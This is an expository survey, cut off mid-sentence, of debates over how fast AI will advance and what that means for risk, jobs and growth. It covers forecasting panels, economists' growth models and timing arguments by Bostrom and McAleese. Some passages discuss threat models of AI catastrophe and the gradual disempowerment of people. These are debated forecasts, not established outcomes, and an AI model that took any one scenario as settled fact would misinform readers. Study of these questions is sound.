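Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects AI to add very little to productivity over a decade. He based the estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) on a short calculation. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy. Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Doing these tasks with AI would cut their cost by about 14% on average. So

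productivity gain ≈ share of tasks × cost saving = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He also expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor. Some of the new work AI creates, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, could add to GDP while leaving people worse off.

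A small gain in productivity can be worse for workers than a large one. In one of Tawil's examples, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. The remaining worker handles more sales, but three people have lost their jobs. If the kiosks had made groceries much cheaper, customers would have spent the savings elsewhere, which would have created other jobs. When the saving is small, the cashiers lose far more than the shop's owner gains.

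Weak AI can also do harm when people give it authority. For several years, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which families' childcare benefits to investigate. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model was far simpler than a modern chatbot, and the harm came mainly from how officials treated the people it flagged.

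Surveillance can be harmful whether or not the technology works well. The wrongful arrests that Bender and Hanna describe came from mistakes, but a system that made no mistakes would let a government follow everyone. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus lists political disinformation, fraud and fake sexual images among the immediate dangers of AI. Even unreliable AI can mass-produce false stories, because the text only has to sound right.

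Unreliable AI can cause problems even when people use it honestly. Tawil points out that if a model is correct 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. A company that has already dismissed the people who could check it may pass the errors on to its customers.

### Claims that events have overtaken

These critics have been less reliable about what AI can do than about the harm it does. Bender and Hanna wrote that AI is "not going to make your job easier". Tawil describes a randomized trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which employees working alone with AI did as well at product development problems as teams without it. In another experiment, start-ups chosen at random for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. AI may still make particular jobs worse, but Bender and Hanna's claim is wrong as a generalization.

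Marcus published an essay in 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Amodei notes that in the four years since, AI has gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Marcus's claims about reliability and employment have been better supported. Tawil quotes his view that "most white collar jobs aren't going anywhere that soon", and the evidence on whether AI is replacing whole jobs is mixed.

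OpenAI's GDPval test consists of professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than human work 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that would take a person several days. In the same month, the best AI system matched the human standard on only 4.17% of those projects. A model can therefore become good at many parts of a job before it can take over the whole job.

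Acemoglu's inputs are also dated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and his evidence on cost savings came from early language models. If companies automated every exposed task, his formula would give a gain of almost 3% over ten years, more than four times his estimate. If the cost saving also doubled, the gain would be almost 6%, which is still less than 0.6 percentage points a year. AI could produce the explosive growth that Barnett and colleagues expect only by doing something the formula leaves out, such as speeding up scientific discovery. Acemoglu left out scientific discovery because he doubted that AI's breakthroughs there would matter much within ten years. METR's findings at Anthropic make that omission harder to defend, at least for research on AI itself.

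The warnings about harm mostly don't depend on the mistaken claims about capability. A critic who accepted all the new evidence would have reason to worry more about surveillance, fraud and job losses. That critic would move up to the rapid-change row of the four-cell table and stay in the harm column.

### Losing influence without a takeoff

Harms such as wrongful arrests are serious, but society can recover from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a permanent loss that requires neither a sudden takeoff nor a scheming AI.

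"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Stories and ideas spread only when people create them and pass them on. AI could take over these roles one at a time, wherever it was cheaper or better. A company that refused to use it would lose business, and a country that refused would fall behind its rivals.

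As people became less necessary, their strikes, spending and votes would count for less, and each loss would make the next more likely. A government normally has reason to protect its citizens from powerful companies, but it would have less if it came to rely on AI for its revenue, administration and army. Eventually, people might be unable to regain influence or even meet their basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

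Having more time would help less here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because each company and country would lose by holding back alone, even if people could see what was happening for decades. But voters would keep real power for much of that period, and could use it to give every citizen a share in the AI economy. Barnett and colleagues' evidence about pensions suggests they might succeed.

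Qatar shows how the two groups could judge the same future differently. Barnett and colleagues see citizens who live well without having to work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises the question of what those citizens could do if their rulers stopped paying them.

The argument assumes that AI will eventually be able to replace people in almost every role. Bender and Hanna doubt that AI can do nearly that much, so they would have no reason to accept it. But the argument applies equally to a transition that takes fifty years and one that takes five, so slow progress doesn't rule out catastrophe.

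### The same positions on jobs

People divide in much the same way on subjects other than extinction. Tawil sorts the most prominent views on AI and employment into three camps.

| Camp | What it expects | Some of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | AI replaces a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade | Amodei, the economist Anton Korinek |
| Patient | AI replaces and assists workers gradually, over several decades or longer | Narayanan and Kapoor, Acemoglu, Bender and Hanna, Marcus |
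| Excited | AI creates more work for people than it eliminates | Andreessen, the economist David Autor |

Tawil thinks the camps disagree about how quickly AI will improve and spread, and about how much new work it will create. These are narrower versions of the questions about speed and outcome. As in the wider debate, fast change is usually paired with harm, because the alarmed camp expects rapid change and mass unemployment, while most of the patient camp expects neither.

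The excited camp expects both fast progress and benefit. Andreessen and other market optimists expect highly capable AI soon, and think markets will produce enough jobs without new policies. Autor is more cautious. He thinks AI could restore middle-class work if people use it well, but calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Many economists who share his conditional optimism also accept the patient camp's reasons for expecting slow change. They think the tasks that AI still can't do will keep people in work.

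People in the patient camp differ greatly in how worried they are. Narayanan and Kapoor are in the same camp as Bender and Hanna because the grouping is based on views about employment, and most of Bender and Hanna's objections are about other things.

Barnett and his colleagues, who founded Mechanize, don't fit any of the three camps. They agree with the alarmed that people will lose their jobs, and expect more losses than most of the alarmed do. Korinek has warned that labor could become optional for the economy, but the founders look forward to that. They disagree with the alarmed about whether people without wages would have other income.

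A person can therefore expect fast progress and a good outcome, or slow progress and a terrible one, without contradiction. To conclude that fast progress is dangerous, a person needs a further belief, such as that AI will become powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Altman and the founders of Mechanize reject that belief. Expecting slow progress to be safe requires believing that people will use the extra time well and keep the power to act on what they learn, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

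## How much danger follows from speed alone

Two people can agree about everything powerful AI would do and still give different odds of disaster, because they expect it at different times. Forecasts from 2026 make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement about danger comes from timing.

Expecting faster progress raises estimates of AI risk partly because most questions about risk have a deadline, usually 2100, and AI can't cause a catastrophe by then unless it is capable of one by then. Suppose two people both think that AGI, whenever it comes, has a 10% chance of soon causing a catastrophe. If one is 90% sure of AGI before 2100 and the other only 30% sure, they will put the risk this century at 9% and 3%. They agree about how dangerous AGI is, and without the deadline they might give the same answer.

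If AI becomes powerful sooner, researchers and governments have less time to prepare, so the 10% would depend on when that happens. This is mostly what people mean when they call speed dangerous.

Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain little of the disagreement among today's specialists about its danger. In the eighth wave of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Someone who shares that estimate would put the risk this century only about a fifth lower than if they were certain AGI would arrive.

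### A slow world and a fast one

In the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of speed more directly. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered once assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once assuming that it is rapid.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's scenarios in more detail. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical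 tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can run a robot in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2100, the rapid figure is still five times the slow one. If rapid progress only brought the same danger forward, the slow figure would catch up over the century. Some of the gap could come from slow worlds in which powerful AI doesn't arrive by 2100. But the panelists' written reasons suggest that the gap reflects differences in preparation, because optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

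The table also shows that experts don't expect everything to depend on the first months of superhuman AI. In the rapid world, half of the risk falls after 2050, two decades after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, humanity's fate depends on a few decisions inside one company.

Panelists disagreed about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Experts and superforecasters both expect smaller disasters, giving 62% and 70% chances respectively that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public gave 35%. Superforecasters as a group have put the risk of extinction far lower than experts have, so they seem to doubt how large a disaster would become.

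Speed matters much less for everyday harms. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, only about 50% more, if it is rapid.

### Two people who differ only about speed

A person's total risk estimate combines the scenarios:

total risk = sum over all scenarios of (chance of the scenario × risk within it).

Suppose two people both accept the median expert's figures for 2100, and leave out the moderate scenario to keep the arithmetic simple. Someone who is 80% sure of rapid progress gets

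0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

Someone who thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance gets

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

The two sides disagree sharply about speed, but one side's estimate of the danger is only three times the other's. The gap is also threefold for 2050 (4.2% against 1.4%). Even if one side were certain of rapid progress and the other certain of slow progress, their estimates would differ only fivefold.

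Real opponents are much further apart. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarizes a 2023 study in which the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. If differences about speed explained a factor of three, a factor of more than fifty would still need another explanation.

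The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different outcomes. The 2023 study counted only extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe on that smaller scale by 2100 at 2.13%, between five and six times their figure for extinction. If the sceptics in the 2023 study had raised their estimate by the same factor, the gap would still have been about thirtyfold, and larger if the worried participants had raised theirs too.

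Medians also don't strictly combine in this way, because the panelist with the median answer for the slow world may not be the one with the median answer for the rapid world. People who think rapid progress is likely may also think it unusually dangerous, in which case part of the apparent disagreement about speed would be about danger.

A more serious limit is that "slow" here describes progress only up to 2030. AGI could still arrive in 2045, and the 2% includes the danger from it. Someone who doubts that anyone will build AGI this century could reasonably go far below 2%, which could make the gap more than fivefold. But this is the arrival effect again, and it can't account for much when the typical superforecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100. It also can't raise anyone's estimate much above 10%, so it doesn't explain how the worried participants reached 20% for a worse outcome.

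Economists show a similar pattern when they forecast the economy. Karger and colleagues separated how likely experts thought each scenario for AI progress was from the economic effects they expected if it happened. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from what they thought highly capable AI would do, and less from how soon they expected it.

### The same AI at a later date

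Forecasters can remove the arrival effect by assuming that AGI arrives in a given period and then estimating the risk. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did this in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022). Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, posted personal estimates on the forum LessWrong in 2022 under the username elifland.

| If AGI arrives | Risk according to Metaculus | Risk according to Lifland |
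|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 50% | 60% |
| In the 2030s | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 16% | 50% |
| 2060 or later | 15% | 45% |

On Metaculus, the risk falls by more than two-thirds, and nearly all of the fall comes from waiting until the 2040s. Lifland, whose estimates fall by only a quarter, concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". In some of the futures Lifland considered, alignment is easy and the date hardly matters. In others, researchers solve it through hard technical work, and more years help. In a third group, success also depends on coordination between the leading developers, and a later date might not help much because those in the lead by then might not care about safety.

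These figures show how the risk varies with the date, which isn't quite the same as how a delay would change the risk. A commenter on Lifland's post pointed out that AGI might not arrive until 2042 because it was hard to build, or because a frightening accident led to a ban that held until North Korea broke it. In the second case, the late date would be a sign that other things had gone wrong. The panel's scenarios have the same problem, because a world with rapid progress by 2030 may differ from a slow one in more than its pace.

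People who assume the same speed can still disagree widely about the danger. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if AGI arrived before 2030. The panel's median expert, assuming AI would surpass the human level by about the same date, gave a 10% chance of a much less severe outcome.

### Rapid progress also brings larger benefits

Rapid AI progress looks better than slow progress in several other respects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from the panel's tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from them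 in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

Many panelists doubted that new treatments would bring about most of this change, since poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from people who need them. Some thought AI would help mainly by making poor regions richer. Others expected the gains to go mostly to people who are already well off.

Forecasters expected almost no change in how satisfied people are with their lives. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had hardly changed the average either.

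Speed makes both very bad and very good outcomes more likely, so the panel's forecasts could be used to argue for either pace. In those forecasts, moving from the slow world to the rapid one adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people, or about 64 million expected deaths. It also prevents 1.15 million deaths a year from three diseases in 2050, which would come to about 58 million if that gap lasted for fifty years. The two totals are close partly by luck, since the first is a minimum (a catastrophe could kill everyone) and the second leaves out cancer, heart disease and everything else that AI might help to cure. Someone can therefore accept that speed is dangerous and still want more of it, especially if they doubt that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction.

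### What else can go wrong in the meantime

Critics of delay also argue that a slower path can be more dangerous overall. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares risks that accumulate every year, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, with one-off risks, such as the first superintelligence. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect humanity from the other dangers, so each year without it prolongs humanity's exposure to them.

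McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about 1 percentage point. The risks that accumulate during the wait add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, based on estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). By these figures, a year of waiting reduces risk by about 300 times as much as it adds.

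The dangers of other new technologies strengthen the case for developing superintelligence quickly. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics and other, less foreseeable human-made dangers carry a combined risk of about 8% this century, nearly as much as the 10% he gives AI. If superintelligence came first, it might help people deal with all of them. McAleese replies that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit. Governments could instead slow down the most dangerous technologies, including AI, and speed up the protective ones.

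McAleese's figures support waiting, at least for a while. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the 1 point a year by which alignment research is supposed to lower the risk from AI. But that 1 point is a guess, and the case for waiting depends on it. If a year of research lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, because the easy problems were already solved or the remaining ones were intractable, hurrying would be safer.

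The expert panel's answers suggest that rapid AI wouldn't do much to reduce other dangers. In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, including 10 percentage points from AI. In the slow world, AI accounted for about 30% of the total risk, so if the risk from AI was 2%, the total was about 7%. That leaves about 5% for other causes in both worlds. If experts expected AI to protect people from those causes, the figure should be lower in the rapid world. This is only a rough inference, because some panelists could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part.

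Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds ordinary deaths to the cost of waiting, as Andreessen does, but works out the consequences in a model. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, rather than with Russian roulette. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could give them 1,400 years by keeping their bodies as healthy as a 20-year-old's, then launching it at once raises their life expectancy whenever

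(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would allow a risk of up to 33%. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Someone who cares about later generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that very long delays could be worthwhile for such a person. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, but Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to build it will prevent people from reaching 65.

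In Bostrom's model, if safety can improve over time, the best delay is usually between a few months and a few years. The delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when they can study the system itself instead of guessing at its design. In many of the model's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it.

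If that is right, the total number of years available for preparation matters less than when they come. A world that reaches AGI in 2045 and releases it within a week might be less well prepared than one that reaches it in 2030 and tests it for two years. This argument depends on developers pausing at that stage, which they may not do with a rival close behind and large profits at stake.

### Computing power that piles up during a pause

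Another argument against delay is about hardware. Heninger illustrates it in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) with an imaginary five-year ban on improving AI. Chips would keep getting better during the ban, so companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubled every two years, it would grow almost sixfold in that time. Five years of progress might happen in one jump, leaving people no chance to learn from the systems in between. Specialists call the unused computing power a "hardware overhang". Bostrom includes this overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

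After a jump of this kind, AI would be at most as advanced as it would have been without the ban, so people would still have gained time, although they would have spent it studying weaker systems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that companies might not catch up at all, but resume their old rate of progress from a lower level. The size of the jump also depends on how the limits end. If a government raised the permitted size of training runs in steps, companies couldn't use all of the extra computing power at once.

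Heninger looked for the same effect in other technologies and found no clear case, apart from a partial and short-lived one in land speed records. A reader of Heninger's post suggested the example of the treaties that limited battleships between the world wars, after which the United States built warships at an enormous rate. Heninger answered that the records of naval tonnage are unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. More persuasively, the reader also pointed out that countries have hardly ever paused an important technology by agreement. With so few pauses to examine, the lack of examples is weak evidence about what would happen after one.

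McAleese worries that cheap computing power could also let more people build superintelligence. Today only a few large companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and inspectors know where to find those companies. After a long delay, small groups without safety staff might be able to train such models, and in the worst case anyone with a personal computer could. Large companies could prevent this by buying the best chips and building superintelligence first, but that would use up the time the delay was meant to provide. McAleese suggests slowing progress in chips as well, or letting only trustworthy organizations use large amounts of computing power.

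## Whether capable AI changes the economy quickly

People who agree about the technology often disagree about how soon powerful AI would change ordinary work once someone builds it. Arguments about racing and pausing concern the earlier question of when someone will build it. If hospitals, banks and factories need decades to adopt AI, governments have time to deal with lost jobs and write new rules. If adoption takes only a few years, people will have much less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor expect from slow diffusion.

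### Electricity, computers and AI

History mostly supports the slow view. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), electrification took 40 years and computerization took 20. The gains from computers were also modest. The information technology boom of the late 1990s, which Karger and colleagues compare with AI, added about 0.65 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and capital).

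AI has some advantages over electricity and computers. Electricity needed power stations, wires and new motors, but a company can offer a new AI model to millions of people overnight. AI may also do part of the work needed to adopt it, such as preparing the documents that a regulator requires. Investors will pay for much of the remaining work if they expect a profit. Computers spread in half the time electricity took, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

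Even capable AI would face obstacles to adoption, as medical imaging shows. AI Frontiers reports that AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to rely on it still needs approval from regulators, a way to bill insurers, and a rule about who pays when the AI misses a tumor. AI can draft the application for approval quickly, but regulators still have to decide whether to grant it.

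Slow sectors can also hold back the whole economy after other sectors have sped up. The economist William Baumol showed that sectors where productivity barely rises, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. If AI transformed software and finance but barely changed hospitals, hospitals would make up more and more of the economy, and overall growth would fall toward theirs.

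### Growth forecasts from 0.1% to 30% a year

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, the lowest being Acemoglu's 0.07, and the other two are 18 and about 30. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about a third larger after ten years, while one that grows by 30% is nearly 14 times as large.

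Forecasters who arrive at the lowest figures start with the tasks AI can do today, then estimate how many of them firms will automate and how much automating each one will save. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, uses this method and arrives at 0.15 percentage points a year. Arnon thinks AI could affect 40% of current GDP, but expects firms to profitably automate only 23% of the exposed tasks. The estimate leaves out new products and improvements in quality.

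Forecasts between 1 and 3 points assume wider use or add a second effect. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points a year in the decade after most businesses adopt AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, so

productivity gain = 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%,

which they spread over ten years. They then add another point a year, because more productive scientists and engineers would also speed up innovation.

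In the models behind the two highest forecasts, AI automates most or all work within about two decades. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth is 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, gives 30% annual growth in world output by 2035. It assumes that a planner invests whatever amount would benefit people most over their lifetimes, which would have been about $25 trillion for AI in 2025. By comparison, five of the largest American technology companies together made about $450 billion in capital investments that year. The 30% figure is therefore an estimate of how AI could affect growth if almost nothing held back investment, and GATE's developers say the model is meant to offer qualitative insights rather than precise predictions.

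Erdil has said he doesn't expect 30% growth within ten years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Barnett expected American growth to exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35. The two later co-founded Mechanize. AI had mastered competition mathematics sooner than Erdil expected, but its planning, common sense and physical work had improved much less. He suspected that these skills are harder, since they took far longer to evolve.

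Erdil has since moved his dates earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Those dates are still late for someone who expects explosive growth, mostly because he doubts AI's abilities, not because he expects firms to adopt new technology slowly.

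### What economists expect

Forecasts from different models are hard to compare because each model uses different assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave odds for the institute's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. They also forecast the economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario. The survey took eight hours on average.

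On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Although they put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%, their median forecast for American economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
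|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Share of output that goes to workers | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The rapid scenario includes AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, but the economists still expected growth like that of the 1990s. The extra percentage point of growth each year would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. They also expected far more people to leave the workforce, with AI causing the loss of around 10 million jobs.

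Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some of these would slow growth even without AI, so a forecast of 2.5% is less conservative than it looks. Most of the government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s are near 2%, and the two for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

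The economists' forecasts may still have stayed too close to the past. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues suggest could have anchored the answers. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, although adjusting for the economists' experience and location changed the results very little. Assuming rapid progress, the AI specialists forecast 5.3% growth by 2050, well above the economists' figure but far below 30%.

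### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If that is right, Acemoglu and Korinek would give similar growth forecasts once they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which measures how widely forecasts are spread and divides the spread among its causes. Suppose Ann and Ben both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and both expect 2% growth without it. If progress is rapid, Ann expects 3% growth and Ben expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are

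Ann: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.2%

Ben: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%.

They agree completely about AI, so the whole gap comes from their views on economics.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the rapid scenario, Ann and Ben are each 2.5 points away from their average of 5.5%. Since that scenario has a 20% chance, their disagreement contributes 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25. Neither knows which scenario will happen, and that uncertainty contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × (5.5 − 2)² = 1.96. The total is 3.21. Disagreement about economics accounts for 39% of it, uncertainty they share accounts for 61%, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for none.

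Real forecasters are also unsure what growth would be within each scenario, which makes the uncertainty larger. The results for annual growth and for workforce participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) were:

| Forecast | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement about the effects of AI | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
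| Economists, growth in 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Economists, participation in 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| AI specialists, growth in 2050 | 68.4% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| AI specialists, participation in 2050 | 37.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |

In every row, disagreement about AI's effects is roughly 50 or more times as large as disagreement about its progress. The method exaggerates this difference. Suppose Ann and Ben agreed that growth would be 5.5% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but Ann gave rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gave it a 30% chance. Their overall forecasts would be 2.35% and 3.05%, a gap of 0.7 points compared with 1 point in the first example. Yet the method would attribute only 6% of the variance to their disagreement, and the rest to uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

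The scenarios also don't capture some disagreement about AI. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those two is more likely counts as a dispute about economics. All three scenarios end in 2030, so two people who expect moderate progress until then could expect very different AI in 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have pictured different abilities under the same label, but think this had a limited effect. Forecasters who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

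Two comparisons simpler than the decomposition also support their conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress above-median odds expected only slightly higher growth than the others. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered some of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the main survey's figure, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2030.

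This evidence about economists in general is stronger than Cunningham's because it shows what people expect when they assume the same AI capabilities. Someone who assumes machines will be better than humans at most tasks and still forecasts 3.5% growth disagrees with GATE about economics. Cunningham's claim better fits Erdil and Barnett, who share much of their economic reasoning and differ mainly about when AI will master everyday skills. Karger and colleagues concede their sample may not include the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations.

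### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Most economists in the survey expected the delays to come after capable AI exists. Narayanan thinks the outside world also slows down the development of capable AI. He and Cotra try to find evidence that would settle whether he is right in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 dialogue in the magazine Asterisk.

Narayanan thinks AI will have to learn many jobs through real use, as self-driving cars did, and people may not want it to practice on them. Mistakes also do more harm in some jobs than in others. He found AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents, because a poor report does the user little harm, while a wrong purchase loses them money.

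Cotra replies that AI could learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulated workplaces, where practice is easy to provide. In her illustration, ten million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real-world examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She also suspects that AI is unreliable because it lacks one or two skills, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes. If AI acquired those skills, many jobs could become possible for it at once, without years of practice in each.

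Narayanan accepted several tests of his view. He would change his mind substantially if developers could build a real-world skill, such as driving a car or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory. A dependable assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation would also be a "big shift" if it appeared in 2025 or 2026. So would a reliable agent that was still too slow and expensive to sell, since he doesn't expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. He thought closing the gap between capability and reliability would probably take a long time, but he didn't consider this logically necessary.

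Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters. Cotra distinguishes the last job that AI takes over from the first place where it has an explosive effect. She argues that doctors and lawyers may adopt AI slowly, but AI companies could use it almost entirely to speed up AI research and chip design. They would put just enough effort into ordinary products to keep investors interested, and the rest of the economy would change late and suddenly. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because so much learning has to happen through use. He also thinks companies have had to put more effort into products than they wanted to.

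They agreed that information from inside the companies would help. Narayanan said he would change many of his views if AI systems there were managing teams, buying supplies and moving large sums of money. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that AI had probably helped to double the pace of model improvement, which supports Cotra's expectation that the largest early effects would be on AI research. This doesn't meet Narayanan's test, which requires companies to trust AI with a much wider range of decisions. His own team also found in 2026 that accuracy was rising much faster than reliability, which suggests that the gap he described hasn't closed.

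### How much people use AI at work

Both sides can cite adoption figures to support their views. Cunningham summarizes sources reporting that about 75% of large firms in the euro area use AI, but fewer than 25% of employees use it regularly. Someone impressed by the speed of deployment would emphasize the first number, while Narayanan and Kapoor would emphasize the second because they don't count access to a tool as diffusion. In May 2026, AI Frontiers reported that US Census Bureau data showed AI implementation below 10% in most sectors, and judged that the sceptics were "winning on points".

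Hours of use better measure the depth of AI adoption. Karger and colleagues gave participants an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of American work hours in 2024, or about 80 minutes of a 40-hour week. The median economist expected that share to be 10.1% in 2030, or 24.2% if AI progress is rapid.

These forecasts help to explain why the economists expected so little extra growth. Suppose AI makes each assisted hour 30% more productive, the figure that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use for cognitive workers. Rapid progress adds about 14 percentage points to the share of assisted hours in 2030, so it raises output by

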